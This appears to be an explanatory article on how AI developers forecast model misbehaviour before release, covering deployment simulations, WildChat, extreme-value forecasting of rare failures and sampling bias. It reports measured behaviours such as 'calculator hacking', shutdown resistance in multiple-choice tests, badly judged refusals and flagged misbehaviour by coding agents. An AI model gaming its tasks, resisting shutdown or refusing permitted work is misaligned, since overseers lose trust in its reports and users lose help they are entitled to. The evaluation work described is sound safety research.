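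Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. If an unreleased model could change real files or send real messages, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool responses. Another model, the judge, then tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulator had it, the figure was 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

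### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built this public dataset of 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share what they wrote.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than guessing but not by enough to settle a close comparison.

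Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat prompts as in real use, although people had written those prompts long before the behavior existed. Old conversations can therefore reveal new failures. However, forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six categories related to tool use as for the others. WildChat has little material of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

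A public dataset also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it judged misaligned. For 11 of the models, there were also published results from Petri, the automated auditor designed to provoke misbehaviour. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

This might mean that everyday and hostile prompts reveal the same underlying quality, so the choice between them would matter little for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures, such as hallucination and badly judged refusals, which WildChat reveals too. Neither ranking would then be good evidence about rare, serious failures. They don't know which explanation is right. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models.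 The second judge they tried gave almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast failures that haven't appeared in a test.

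An ordinary test records whether a model's reply to a prompt was good or bad. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the chance that the prompt produces a bad reply, which they call its elicitation probability. A tester can measure it by generating many replies to the same prompt. If the failure is one specific sentence, the tester can calculate the probability directly from the model. A model will nearly always pass an ordinary test on a prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent, but it will still give a bad reply about once in a thousand tries.

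Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast how high these will be, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

score = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then assume that the highest scores follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, one of three that the largest values approach under fairly general conditions. If Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, the assumption implies that for large n

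Q(n) = A + B × log n

where A and B are constants. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore adds the same amount to the score. The tester fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

In an invented example, a tester measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts and finds the values in the first two rows. The values in the other two rows come from extending the line.

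| Share of prompts above this level | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.67% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 28.7% |

−log p halves between the first two rows, so the line implies that it halves again with each further factor of ten. A test with one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures. According to the forecast, 100,000 prompts of the same kind would produce about four failures.

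Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They report that the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but the large errors were mostly for tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolates from all the prompts instead of the top ten.

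In those experiments, a reply counted as bad only if it matched one particular sentence. A smaller experiment counted a reply as bad if it contained a key ingredient or step, which is closer to what a developer cares about. Its forecasts, for up to 10,000 prompts, were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether a model would resist being shut down. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do.

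The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when this is false, and they point out that people who want harmful information may adapt their requests to the model. The deployments in their experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular assistant might receive millions of times as many prompts. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and a tester has to know which failure to look for.

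### Whether a representative sample is neutral

When test prompts are a random sample of real use, nobody picks the individual prompts, so a developer can't quietly leave out the ones on which its model does badly. How often a model misbehaves in a given collection of conversations is also a question of fact, and a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. But the test isn't fully neutral, because someone still has to decide which conversations belong in the collection and how much each one counts.

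Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random, so their sample is representative of messages, and each person counts in proportion to how many they send. Suppose 95 people each send 2 messages a week and 5 people each send 100. The 5 heavy users supply 500 of the 690 messages, or 72 percent of the test. A failure that mainly affects occasional users, such as explanations that beginners misunderstand, will then get little weight. Anthropic's study of personal guidance instead filtered its sample for unique users, which makes it representative of people. People who gave up on the product after a bad experience are missing from both samples.

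The collection also has gaps. The ChatGPT part of the study leaves out:

- people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in the user's history
- OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build the models into their products
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
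- conversations with file attachments

It also covers only the reasoning models. Some of the excluded conversations may contain serious failures. Someone who wants to discuss an affair or an illness has a reason to use a Temporary Chat or refuse data sharing, and a conversation about an uploaded contract or blood test is excluded because it has an attachment. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates best represent the conversations left after this filtering.

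OpenAI's simulations of coding agents draw on its employees' work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than the model before it. OpenAI treats this result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because its customers use the agent differently.

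A test that copies real use is least neutral about severity, because it treats all failures as equally severe. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by reporting each category separately. GPT-5.4's rates for all 20 categories would add up to about 1,444 cases per 100,000 replies, including 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm. In that total, a 1.2 percent fall in fabricated facts would be enough to hide a doubling of those unsafe replies.

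Separate reporting doesn't help with failures that are too rare to appear. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. They therefore want developers to keep using stress tests for such risks. They also suggest stratified sampling, which includes extra conversations of the kinds most likely to go wrong. Stratified sampling would still miss failures that depend on a new ability, because nobody could have used that ability in the old conversations.

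### What each test can tell a developer before a release

OpenAI used both Challenging Prompts and deployment simulation before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and the two tests showed different problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the main decline on Challenging Prompts was in gore, where the share of acceptable replies fell from 80.0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 70.8 percent. The two models scored almost the same on sexual content. The simulation forecast a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. The only other significant change in the simulation was a fall of roughly 40 percent in bad replies about mental health.

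Both tests could be right. The new model may do worse on the hardest requests for gore, even if few people make them, and it may have become slightly more permissive with ordinary sexual requests that aren't in the hard set. Chance could also explain one of the simulation's findings. OpenAI used a 10 percent significance level and didn't correct for testing several categories, so ten comparisons could produce about one false alarm even if nothing had changed. The company judged that the rate of disallowed sexual content was still low and that the rise didn't materially change the model's overall risk.

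| Test | What a developer can learn | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of recent conversations | Roughly how often known failures will occur, and whether a common one will get much worse | Very rare failures, and failures in products or uses outside the sample |
| Challenging Prompts | Whether the model still fails in difficult cases that earlier models got wrong | How often those failures occur in real use |
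| Red-teaming and other stress tests | Whether a serious failure is possible | How often ordinary users will encounter it |
| Extrapolation from elicitation probabilities | Whether a known failure is likely to appear at a larger scale | Failures that need a kind of prompt missing from the test |
| Public conversations such as WildChat | A rough comparison of models from different companies | Most failures of agents, and failures in newer kinds of use |

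A reassuring result from one row doesn't cancel a bad result from another. If red-teamers get a model to help with a weapon, a simulation with no such cases doesn't justify going ahead, because the sample was probably too small to contain any. If a model does badly on Challenging Prompts but the simulation forecasts a low rate of failures, the developer has to decide whether the harm to the few people affected is acceptable.

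How far to trust a forecast depends on how accurate earlier ones were. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. When it simulated GPT-5.5 in that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. But the earlier simulation had also forecast almost none for GPT-5.4, so OpenAI will have to look at real conversations to find out whether the behaviour has stopped.
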